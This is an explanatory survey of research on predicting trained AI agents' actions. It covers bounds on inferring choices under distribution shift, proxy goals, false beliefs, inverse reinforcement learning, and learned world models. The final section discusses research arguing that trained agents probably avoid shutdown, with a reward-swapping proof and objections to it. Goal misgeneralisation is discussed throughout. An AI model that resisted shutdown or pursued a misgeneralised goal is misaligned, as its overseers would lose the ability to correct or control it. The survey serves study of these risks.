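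So far, the observer and the agent have both known that Z will be 1. Often they know only that a variable will differ in some way. Suppose staff tell the AI that patients' blood pressure has different causes at the new hospital, but not what they are. By Theorem 3, the observer then can't rule out any action, whatever the training data. For instance, the AI might assume that every patient now has the blood pressure level they did not have before. Training never showed how either treatment works on any patient at their other level, so the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1 across compatible models.

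Theorem 4 shows how much it helps to know what the new population looks like. Bellot and colleagues imagine that the AI moves from mostly young patients to older ones, of whom 90% have Z = 1 instead of 40%. Both the AI and the observer know this figure. The limits for patients with Z = 1 then follow from counting 100 new patients:

1. If all 100 had Z = 1, the tablet would cure at least 40 and fail on at most 60, as before. Those 60 might all be among the 90 who really have Z = 1, so the tablet cures at least 30 of the 90.
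2. If all 100 had Z = 1, the injection would cure at most 80. They might all be among the 90, so the injection cures at most 80 of the 90.
3. The gap in the tablet's favour is therefore at least 30/90 − 80/90, or −5/9, which the paper gives as −0.55.

With the treatments swapped, the formula gives −1, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. This figure is too low because the formula allows the tablet to cure 100 patients out of 90. Limiting the cures to 90 raises it to −0.89. Bellot and colleagues note that this bound, unlike the one in Theorem 1, is not always the best possible.

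When Z is the only thing the AI observes about a patient, Theorem 4 lets the observer rule out a treatment if the lowest gap from Theorem 1 is greater than the share of new patients who do not have Z = 1. In the successful case, that gap was 0.44, so the prediction holds as long as more than 56% of the new patients have Z = 1.

The theorem also assumes that nothing else about the patients changes. If older patients absorb tablets less well for reasons unrelated to blood pressure, the counting argument fails, because the record of young patients no longer limits how many older patients the tablet will cure.

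### Weaker assumptions about the agent

Real agents are unlikely to have entirely correct beliefs, maximise perfectly and want exactly what the observer measures, so Bellot and colleagues relax these assumptions one at a time. They also consider what an observer gains by knowing more about the agent's world model. The table compares the results for the medical AI.

| Assumptions | Lowest gap, tablet over injection | Lowest gap, injection over tablet |
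|---|---|---|
| Grounded, with Z set to 1 for everyone | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Grounded, with Z = 1 in 90% of new patients | −0.55 | −1 |
| Only approximately grounded, with Z set to 1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Pursues a proxy for the observed utility, with Z set to 1 | −0.64 | −0.82 |

An agent is **approximately grounded** if its beliefs about the training environment are within some distance δ of the truth. The observer then takes the worst case over all the beliefs the agent might have and all the world models that fit them. In the example, the AI's probability for any event can be wrong by up to 0.1. Bellot and colleagues estimated the lowest gaps by randomly sampling sets of beliefs within this distance. Sampling can miss the worst case, and an exact calculation gives slightly lower gaps of −0.6 and −0.9.

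In the simple case without context, an error of δ about each treatment lowers the gap by at most 2δ, so the successful prediction, which has a gap of 0.44, still holds with errors of 0.1 and can fail only if they reach 0.22. Moderate errors about the training environment matter much less than the lack of evidence about patients who never had Z = 1.

**Near-maximisation.** Some agents can't reliably tell apart two actions of almost equal value. The observer can rule out an action for such an agent only if the lowest gap exceeds a threshold λ, instead of zero. With a gap of 0.44, the prediction holds for any λ below 0.44.

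This relaxation does not cover noisy choice, where the agent sometimes also takes much worse actions. An observer can't completely rule out any action for a noisy agent, but the lowest gap still limits how often it takes the worse one. With two actions, the Boltzmann formula gives the worse action a probability of at most 1/(1 + exp(βΔ)), where Δ is the lowest gap. If Δ is 0.44 and β is 10, the AI prescribes the injection at most 1.2% of the time.

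The AI may have learned a **proxy utility**, its own idea of health that only roughly matches the test result the observer uses to measure success. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two relate, the gap can again be anything from −1 to 1. In the example, Bellot and colleagues assume that whenever the test shows a cure, the AI also counts the patient as cured at least 90% of the time. In the worst case for the tablet, the AI counts only 90% of the tablet's known cures at Z = 1, or 36% of all patients, and counts every patient who gets the injection as cured, so the gap is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64.

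This bound can never rule anything out, because it can't rise above zero even with perfect data. The assumption limits how many cures the AI overlooks, but not how many failures it mistakes for cures. Suppose the observer also knows that the AI counts at most 10% of the failures at Z = 1 as cures. In the successful case, the tablet then scores at least 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The injection scores at most 0.27 for its real cures, 0.063 for failures that the AI counts as cures, and 0.1 for patients who never had Z = 1. The gap is at least about 0.30, so the observer can rule out the injection. Predicting an agent with a proxy goal is therefore possible in principle, but the observer needs to know about both kinds of mismatch.

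Friedl and colleagues object that this relaxation covers only goals that are correlated with the observed utility, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the correlation can break down in the new environment. Bellot and colleagues reply in effect that the observer doesn't need to know how the two goals are related outside training, because the bounds already allow for that uncertainty. Both points hold for the delivery robot. Green doors and parcels were perfectly correlated in the old building, so the relaxation covers a robot that wants green doors. But red doors never hid a parcel in that building, so the lowest gap is −1, and the method avoids a wrong prediction about this robot by making none.

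**Known causal structure.** Knowing more about the agent's world model can make predictions much more precise. Suppose that patients' fitness explains any difference between those who naturally have Z = 1 and those who do not. Then the success rates observed at Z = 1 apply to all patients with the same fitness. The only remaining unknown is how many patients will be fit once the drug has changed their blood pressure.

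As before, let 40% of training patients have Z = 1, and let half of these be fit. After the second drug sets everyone's blood pressure, the share of fit patients could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Suppose that at Z = 1 the tablet cures 90% of fit patients and 70% of unfit ones, while the injection cures 50% and 30%. The tablet then cures at least 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 74% of patients, and the injection at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 46%. These bounds give a lowest gap of 0.28, compared with −0.44 without the assumption about fitness.

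However, the AI has to believe the assumption about fitness. The assumption may be true of the patients and still be missing from the AI's world model, because grounding covers only the effects of the AI's own actions. Bellot and colleagues suggest that developers could tell the AI about the structure so that it updates its model, but the developers would then need a way to check that it had.

### What the agent thinks is fair or harmful

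An observer may also want to know whether an agent thinks its decisions are unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues use definitions of unfairness and harm that depend on *counterfactuals*, which describe what would have happened to the same person if something had been different.

An AI's decision is defined as fair to members of one group if, according to the AI's world model, they would on average have done equally well had they belonged to another group. The fairness gap is this hypothetical average minus the actual one. Suppose the decision turns out well for 70% of the group. The AI might believe that none of them would have done well in the other group, or that all of them would, so the gap can be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Theorem 5 shows that the range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, because the training record never shows the same person in both groups. Behaviour therefore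 can't show whether an AI regards its decision as unfair or as close to fair.

Bellot and colleagues also consider direct discrimination, the effect of changing someone's group while holding everything else the AI observes fixed. The AI's behaviour narrows down what it could believe about the size of this effect somewhat more, but by their formula, zero always remains possible.

Behaviour says more about harm. A treatment harms a patient, on their definition, if it fails where a default treatment would have worked. The bounds printed in Theorem 6 use the chosen treatment's success rate where this definition calls for its failure rate, so they actually limit how often both treatments would work. With the failure rate, the AI's estimate of how many patients it harms lies between

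max(0, s₀ − s) and min(s₀, 1 − s),

where s is the success rate of the chosen treatment and s₀ that of the default. If the AI chooses a treatment that cures 30% of patients over a default that cures 80%, it must believe that it harms between 50% and 70% of them. If its treatment cures 70% and the default 50%, it may believe that it harms nobody or as many as 30%. Training shows how often each treatment works, but not whether they work on the same people.

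This limit also applies to more capable agents. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends the work on recovering world models from agents that achieve many goals. It finds that an observer cannot recover counterfactuals without further assumptions, even when the observer can approximately recover the effects of actions.

### Do trained agents meet the conditions?

Grounding is a stronger condition than doing well in training. The medical AI could choose the better treatment for ordinary patients even if it knew only that the tablet cures 60% of them and the injection 40%. To be grounded, it must also know how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Reinforcement learning does little to teach an agent details that never affect its decisions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only on the transitions that matter most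 for their decisions. An observer should assume that such an agent is at best approximately grounded, with larger errors about details that didn't affect its choices.

The observer also needs to know the results of every action, including those the agent avoids. Bellot and colleagues therefore exclude agents that never varied their choices in the available data, and suggest that an agent may explore before it settles on a policy. Data from a finished medical AI that always prescribes the tablet would show nothing about the injection's effects. A clinical trial could supply the missing data, because a grounded agent's beliefs match the true effects no matter who measured them. The formula doesn't use the agent's own choices, so it gives the same prediction for any two grounded agents with the same utility function, however differently they were built.

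The agent must also know what has changed. If nobody tells the medical AI about the second drug, it will probably treat the new patients like ordinary ones and prescribe the tablet, which did better in training both overall and among patients with Z = 1. This AI is easier to predict than one that knows about the drug and has to work out its effects.

The theorems also assume unlimited data, but this seems to matter less. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) estimated bounds of the same kind from small samples, using a neural network trained on simulated causal models. In systems of two yes-or-no variables, the average width of the bounds fell only from 0.70 with 10 samples to 0.63 with 400. With an older method, it fell from 0.92 to 0.63. More data of the same kind probably can't remove most of the remaining width.

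The theory does not cover some other agents. Its causal models have no feedback loops, so the bounds may be unreliable where an agent's actions and its surroundings keep affecting each other. An AI trained never to take certain actions, whatever their expected utility, may also refuse a treatment that is best under every compatible world model.

The bounds also count every compatible world model, including implausible ones. Under model 2, raising blood pressure makes the injection work on every patient it failed on at the lower pressure, and stops the tablet from working on every patient it cured at that pressure. A doctor might find that hard to believe, but the observer can't rule out the injection while model 2 remains possible. Bellot and colleagues contrast their approach with work by Yoshua Bengio and others that gives each candidate model a probability based on the data. Using these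 probabilities can produce a useful forecast where the bounds produce none, but its accuracy depends on the assumptions about which models are likely.

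## What happens when the agent's world model is wrong?

An agent with a wrong world model can act against its own goal. Suppose the footbridge in the delivery robot's new building has only a 0.2 chance of holding, but the robot believes the chance is 0.9. It estimates the expected utility of crossing at 8, so it crosses, although the true expected utility is −6. An observer who knows what the robot believes will predict this, but one who assumes the robot knows the true chance will expect it to stay, and may then conclude from the crossing that it has a different goal.

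### Where the errors come from

Training corrects an agent's beliefs only about things the agent encounters during training. A robot that has never been near a bridge may assume that one will hold its weight because corridor floors always did. Training also leaves shortcuts in place if they always work. If every walkway with a handrail was strong, a robot that judges walkways by their handrails does as well in training as one that judges them by their beams, but only the second would recognize that a bridge with a handrail and rotten beams is unsafe.

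A world model can also lack a variable. If every parcel in training weighed two kilograms, the robot had no need to represent weight, and it will treat a bridge as equally safe with a load of two kilograms or forty. The robot can be grounded in its training environment and still be badly wrong in the new building.

Hidden common causes can mislead an agent that learns from records of what others did. Suppose the robot learned about the footbridge from recordings of human couriers. The bridge holds only on dry days, which are one day in five. The couriers knew this and made 90% of their crossings on dry days, so the weather affected both whether they crossed and whether the bridge held. Because the recordings don't include the weather, the robot would infer that a crossing succeeds 90% of the time. If it then crossed on a random day, its chance of success would be only 20%. It would have learned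 the correct rate if it had tried the bridge itself on random days.

A belief can also be true when training ends and become false later. If the bridge was sound during training and has rusted since, better training would not have helped. The robot would have to inspect the bridge or hear about the rust.

### A false belief can look like a different goal

Suppose the observer knows that the bridge has a 0.2 probability of holding and that the robot values reaching the parcel at 10, and assumes that the robot knows this probability too. If the penalty for falling is L, the expected value of crossing is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × L, which is positive only if L is below 2.5. When the robot crosses, the observer must therefore conclude that L is below 2.5, when it is actually 10.

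The observer's wrong conclusion still gives correct predictions at the same bridge. But suppose the robot comes to another bridge, and both know it has a 0.4 chance of holding. The observer estimates that crossing is worth at least 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 2.5 to the robot, and so predicts that it will cross. Crossing is actually worth 4 − 6 = −2 to the robot, so it stays. The table compares the robot with one description the observer might settle on.

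| | Believed chance that the first bridge holds | Cost of a fall | Value of crossing the first bridge | Value of crossing the second bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | 0.9 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| The observer's description | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The observer can also make the opposite mistake. A robot that gives a bridge a 0.2 chance of holding, when the true chance is 0.9, will refuse to cross. An observer who assumes the robot knows the true chance must conclude that its penalty for falling is more than 90, or that it hardly wants the parcel. Either way, the observer will wrongly expect the robot to refuse a bridge that they both know holds 80% of the time.

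The observer could treat the first crossing as a random slip. With noisy choice and β = 0.5, a robot that knew the bridge's strength and valued a fall at −10 would still cross about 5% of the time. The chance that five copies of that robot would all cross is about one in four million.

A better method is to infer the goal and the belief together, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(goal, belief) × P(actions | goal, belief),

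where ∝ means "is proportional to". *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a fuller version that follows the agent's beliefs from step to step, but then simplifies it by assuming that the agent knows its environment perfectly. Without that assumption, one crossing barely distinguishes the two descriptions in the table. At β = 0.5, the robot with the false belief crosses 98% of the time and the one that hardly minds falling crosses 55% of the time, so a crossing multiplies the odds of the false belief by only 1.8. If the robot then refuses the second bridge, the odds rise by a further factor of 3.7. The second bridge is more informative because the observer already knows what the robot believes about it.

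### An observer that learned about false beliefs

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child says where Sally will look for it. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built a neural network that passed a test of this kind on simulated agents. The agents moved around small grids and saw only part of their surroundings, so they could be wrong about where things were. The network received the whole grid as input.

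Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to predict what an agent will do next. One part of the network summarises the agent's earlier runs, another summarises its current run, and a third uses both summaries to make the prediction. The network learned from many agents how their behaviour depends on what they have seen, without being given a formula for rational choice. With further training, it could also predict an agent's beliefs, including false ones.

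This approach needs a large population of agents to learn from. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the network's predictions were tuned to the kind of agent it had been trained on. Developers who have just built the first agent of a new kind have no population of that kind to train the network on.

### Inferring the mistaken model

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, recover an agent's mistaken beliefs about what its actions do, which they call its internal dynamics. The method has four steps:

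1. Watch the agent perform several tasks with known rewards.
2. Assume that it chooses noisily, with values calculated from its own internal dynamics.
3. Find the internal dynamics that make its actions most likely, requiring them to be the same in every task.
4. Use these dynamics to infer what the agent wants in new tasks.

Observing a single task is not enough to infer what a robot believes about its moves. If the robot always heads for the same parcel, the observer can explain any move by supposing that the robot thinks it leads straight to the parcel. With several destinations, that explanation would require the robot to believe that the same move leads to a different place in each task. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the candidate beliefs to outcomes that some real action could produce. This improved accuracy when the agent's beliefs were similar to reality.

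They tested the method in a grid world, on simulated users who had badly wrong beliefs about the effects of their moves. Standard inverse reinforcement learning learned the wrong rewards when it assumed that the users knew the real effects, but it learned accurate rewards when it used the beliefs the method had inferred. Another method, which estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time, did better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards.

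The team then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and their actions best fit the dynamics of a slower game. The researchers' software then estimated where each player expected the craft to go and fired the thrusters that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

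These results don't prove that the players misunderstood the physics. Someone who understands gravity but reacts too slowly may also play as if the game were slower, and the assistance, which reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, could have helped such a player too. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version to save effort. The inferred dynamics could still predict how people play, but misunderstanding the physics and simplifying it imply different behaviour if the players have more time to think.

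The method also assumes that the agent's beliefs don't change during observation, so it is better suited to a robot whose network is fixed than to one that is still learning. In the continuous tasks, including Lunar Lander, the internal dynamics had at most seven adjustable parameters, far fewer than a realistic model of an office building or a website would need.

### How much do small errors matter?

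An observer's estimate of an agent's beliefs will never be exact, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a tiny error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's assumed dynamics differ at all from those the agent uses, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 from the true one, so it may be no better than a randomly chosen reward.

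The cause is the ambiguity in the lift example, where several rewards had the same average over the floors where the lift might stop. Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with the two rewards below, for an agent on a grid that may be slippery. On a slippery grid, an agent that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way.

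| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Moving diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Moving straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Moving diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Moving straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Average for choosing "right" on a slippery grid | 1 | 1 |
| Value of choosing "right" on a dry grid | 1 | −1 |

An agent that believes the grid is slippery goes right with either of two rewards. On a grid it knows is dry, it goes right with the first reward and left with the second. An observer who sees the agent go right and wrongly assumes it believed the grid was dry will conclude that it likes going right. If the agent has the second reward, the observer will predict that it goes right on a grid it knows is dry, when it actually goes left.

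The theorem covers arbitrarily small errors because it allows any reward, however strange. Suppose the delivery robot believes the lift is equally likely to stop on either floor, while the observer assumes the robot believes the chances are 51% and 49%. If the robot values the two stops at 9 and −1, a ride is worth 4 to the robot and 4.1 by the observer's calculation, a negligible difference. For the observer to calculate 8 while the ride is still worth 4 to the robot, the two values would have to be 204 and −196. Few plausible goals contain such large values that almost cancel out.

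Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards makes a method count as unreliable. They suggest that an observer who can rule out some rewards in advance may avoid the problem. Their longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about how people choose led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better assumptions reduced the errors. It is therefore still worth making the assumed beliefs more accurate, even though this guarantees nothing in the worst case.

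Any error in the observer's assumption about how steeply the agent discounts later rewards can also badly distort the inferred reward. But an error about β, which measures how reliably the agent chooses the better option, only rescales the reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### What networks learn about streets and orbits

Researchers have tested how accurate learned world models are by training neural networks on simple, fully understood environments. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict a Manhattan taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and turns so far. The researchers then drew the street map that the networks' routes implied. Their method kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could, adding a false one only when a route required it.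 The resulting map still looked nothing like Manhattan's grid.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the inside of one of these networks and found a highly faithful map of Manhattan. Experiments that changed the network's internal activity showed that it uses this map to navigate. The errors may therefore come from the mechanisms that track the taxi's position or choose its turns. An observer who knew only about the map would predict better routes than the network produces. Seeing only the routes, however, might lead an observer to underestimate how well the network would do with help tracking the taxi's position.

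A network can also make excellent predictions without a general model of what causes the events it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where the planets would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it a little further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on a planet's mass and not on its distance from the sun. The same search found Newton's law when applied to a model that received the true masses and positions.

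Vafa and colleagues found a likely explanation in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict moves from records of games, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the board it produced still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict the next move and lost some of the rest. Networks that relied less on the true board also did worse at learning new tasks about it, such as judging which player had more pieces.

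In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to how the data were presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to make the network less sensitive to its own errors. They then tested what information they could recover from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity.

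| Earlier positions the network could use | R² for gravitational force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network given a long record of a planet's positions fitted an ellipse to its path and extended it, as Johannes Kepler might have done. A network given only two positions had to calculate the force, as Isaac Newton did. The ellipse-fitting network predicted ordinary orbits more accurately. But if a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, that network would fit one ellipse to positions from before and after the collision, while the force-calculating network would need only two new positions to predict accurately again. Liu and colleagues expect models of causes to cope better with very unfamiliar situations, though they did not test this. Their results show that knowing how developers built a network can help an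 observer guess which of several equally accurate world models it has learned.

### How well do language models predict what actions do?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as simulators of five text environments. After each action, the model had to predict the environment's exact response. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was the best or close to the best of the seven general models in most environments, and for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model that the team trained on tens of thousands of recorded interactions. The team also had agents carry out whole tasks inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The last column compares the success rate of these replays with that of agents that acted in the real environment from the start.

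| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Success of replays relative to acting directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 99.9% | 96% |
| Science experiments | 57% | 73% | 99% | 91% |
| Text adventures | 18% | 49% | 71% | 92% |
| Online shopping | 59% | 57% | 79% | 67% |
| Software tools | 0% | 0% | 49% | not tested |

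Exact matching is harsh because it can count a correct prediction as wrong if the wording differs. This is probably why the replays succeeded so often in the text adventures. The problem in the shop is real, because its search results are too varied for a short record to reveal. An observer can therefore expect a well-trained agent's beliefs to be nearly true in an environment with a few fixed rules, but not in an open-ended one.

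The errors that matter for predicting an agent are those that would change what it does. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, edited simulated shop pages to remove either irrelevant products or the product the agent was looking for. A standard measure of text similarity scored the pages without the target product higher (0.97) than those without irrelevant products (0.86), because more of their text was unchanged. But only removing the target product changed the agent's next action.

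Huang and colleagues then trained a simulator to make the agent's recorded next action as likely after the simulated page as after the real one. They counted the tasks that an agent completed in the real shop and measured the share it also completed when they replayed its actions from the simulator. This share rose from 76% to 84% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, although the simulator's exact-match accuracy stayed at 79%. It rose by only one percentage point for the newer GPT-5.

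### Do agents act on what they predict?

Predicting an agent's behavior from its beliefs and goals assumes that the agent uses its world model to choose actions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by letting nine models that process text and images try out actions in a simulator before acting. In the four tasks that required action, such as crossing a frozen lake and pushing boxes into place, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its forecasts were correct.

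Most of the models nevertheless did slightly worse on average in these tasks when they had the simulator, and only the GPT-5 models improved. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and across all the experiments, which included questions about images, the models misused about 15% of its forecasts. For the models that didn't improve, an observer who calculated the best action from the simulator's forecasts would often have made a wrong prediction, even with the right goal and a perfect world model.

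An agent can also improve at a task while its predictions get worse. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model to predict what it would observe after each action in a household environment. Some copies learned from the true next observations and others from observations taken from unrelated moments. A third group received random rewards, regardless of what they predicted.

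| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11% |
| True observations | 57% | 37% |
| Unrelated observations | 27% | 35% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30% |

Training on unrelated observations made the model's predictions much worse but tripled its success rate. All the trained copies compared more actions before choosing and spent much less time repeating the same steps. These agents had a list of allowed actions. When they had to come up with actions themselves, those trained on true observations completed 9% of the tasks, while the other two trained groups each completed about 14%.

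In one run, a copy trained on unrelated observations was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It reasoned that heating the apple there would not work and considered the stove, but then used the microwave successfully. An observer who took its stated prediction as its belief would have expected it to go to the stove. Beliefs inferred from such an agent's past choices predict its behaviour better than the forecasts it gives when asked. However, Che and colleagues tested only a small model, and the stated probabilities of more capable models have matched their behaviour better.

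## What follows if every goal that fits training is equally likely?

If every goal that fits an agent's training is equally likely, and nearly all of them would lead it to take the same action in a new situation, an observer can predict that action without knowing which goal the agent has. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) use this method in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* to argue that a trained agent will probably avoid shutdown. Because they derive this specific behaviour from explicit assumptions about goals, it is fairly easy to see where the prediction could fail.

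### Swapping rewards

The argument relies on swapping rewards, where "reward" again means the agent's own utility function. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) used such swaps to study agents that always choose the best action, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the method to other agents. The second paper illustrates it with a position in Pac-Man where the character dies if he goes left and can reach a cherry or an apple if he goes right. Suppose dying is worth 10 to him, the cherry 5 and the apple 0. The table shows every way to rearrange these rewards.

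| Dying | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Dying |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Dying |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man survives under four of the six goals. Swapping the rewards for dying and the cherry turns each goal that favours dying into one that favours survival, and swapping the rewards for dying and the apple turns it into a different one that also favours survival. In general, if n different swaps each turn every goal that favours option A into one that favours option B, and the resulting goals are all different, then at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A.

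The agent doesn't have to choose perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if swapping rewards changes its choices like this. Choosing with some randomness qualifies, but always going left regardless of the rewards does not. Neither does a learning algorithm too weak to find the better options. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an older algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing the value of items elsewhere could not make it leave.

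### Shutting down or carrying on

Suppose engineers move the delivery robot to a building it has never seen. In the entrance hall, it can shut itself down, which always leads to a final state where nothing more happens, or go to any of nine rooms. Each room is *revisitable*, meaning the robot can ensure that it always comes back.

Let V be the number of visits the robot can make to a room, with later visits discounted. If it goes straight to a room and stays there, and its discount factor γ is 0.9, V is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. The shutdown state pays its reward only once. Krakovna and Kramar's proof then works as follows:

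1. Take any goal that fits training and makes shutdown the best choice. Let T be its reward for the shutdown state and R its reward for one of the rooms. Since shutdown is best, T is at least V × R. If V is above 1, T is greater than R.
2. Swap the two rewards, so that the room is worth T and the shutdown state R.
3. Going to the room is now worth V × T, which is more than R, so shutdown is no longer the best choice.
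4. The robot visited neither state in training, so the swap doesn't change the rewards it received there. The new goal fits training as well as the old one did.
5. Repeat this for each of the n rooms. Each swap moves the high reward to a different room, so the new goals are all different.

So for every goal that favours shutdown, at least n others don't. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for nine rooms.

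The share of goals that avoid shutdown can be exactly 90% or higher, depending on the rewards. If one of the ten states is worth 100 and the others are worth 1 each, the robot shuts down only when the shutdown state is the one worth 100, because staying in a room worth 1 earns only 10. That happens in one arrangement out of ten, so 90% of these goals avoid shutdown. If the ten rewards are instead the numbers from 1 to 10, the robot never shuts down, because staying in the best room earns at least 90 and shutting down earns at most 10.

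The rooms have an advantage because the robot can collect their rewards repeatedly, so the advantage depends on how much weight the robot gives to later visits. Suppose the robot takes 10 steps to reach a room and 10 more for each return. V is then γ⁹/(1 − γ¹⁰), which is about 0.6 when γ is 0.9 and 1.6 when γ is 0.95. The room counts towards n only in the second case. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit, so every state the robot can reach and revisit eventually counts.

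### What the argument assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list most of their assumptions and ask for future work to relax them. The table also includes assumptions that appear only in their set-up or proof.

| Assumption | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The agent learned a goal in training and chooses the best action for it | An agent that only repeats a habit may shut down whatever most goals recommend |
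| Training picks a goal at random, with equal chances, from all those that fit | Training might favour goals that recommend shutdown |
| The agent can't reach any training state from the new state | Training limits the rewards of familiar states, so the observer can't freely swap them |
| The shutdown state did not occur in training | Training might already have shown what it is worth to the agent |
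| Rewards are never negative | Shutdown might be the least bad option |
| The discount factor is high | Later visits have to be worth enough |
| The shutdown state pays its reward only once | If it paid at every step, a room that the robot could visit only every other step might still lose after the swap |
| There are finitely many states and actions | The proof rearranges a finite list of rewards |

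The assumption about negative rewards is easy to overlook. Suppose the shutdown state is worth −1 and every room is worth −2 per visit. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with one room's makes that room worth −1 per visit and shutdown worth −2. With V at 10, staying in that room gives a total of −10, so the robot still shuts down, as it did before the swap. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) mentions an extreme case from earlier work, in which an agent receives a negative reward everywhere except in the shutdown state and so shuts down as soon as it can.

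The assumption about training states requires that the agent can never get from the new situation back to a state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar give CoinRun as an example, because a level with the coin somewhere else never turns into one with the coin at the end, where it was in training. If the robot had visited six of the nine rooms in training, only the other three would be available for swaps, and the guarantee would drop to 75%.

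The proof also needs the new building to have been unreachable during training, a condition Krakovna and Kramar don't list. If the robot could have walked in but never did, nothing there can have been worth the trip, so a goal that put a very large reward in one of the rooms would not fit the training record.

### Are the goals equally likely?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the goals that fit training are not all equally likely. Suppose someone finds another person's albino snake unattended. They could steal it, kill it, use it to scare children or walk away. A decent person has probably never been in this situation but will almost certainly walk away, and the number of bad options makes little difference. If every goal that fitted the person's past were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall as the number of options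 grew.

Thorstad argues that people and trained systems learn to respond to features of a situation, such as whether something is theft, which carry over to new cases. If a model has learned not to steal garden snakes, it will probably not steal an albino one either. Similarly, an agent that honours shutdown requests in familiar situations may well do so in unfamiliar ones.

Early experiments on goal misgeneralisation support this part of the objection. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese in their maze game, the agent still went to the top right corner. If training had picked at random among all possible rewards for the new mazes, the agent would have been just as likely to head for any other square. But the agent carried over a tendency to seek the location rather than the cheese, so the features that carry over may not be the ones the developers intended.

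The theorem's conclusion holds only on its assumptions, so the objection doesn't refute it. Krakovna and Kramar call one of these assumptions, the random choice of a goal, a simplifying assumption. But an observer can't apply the 90% figure to a real agent without a reason to think that all the assumptions hold for that agent, and the evidence is against the random choice of a goal.

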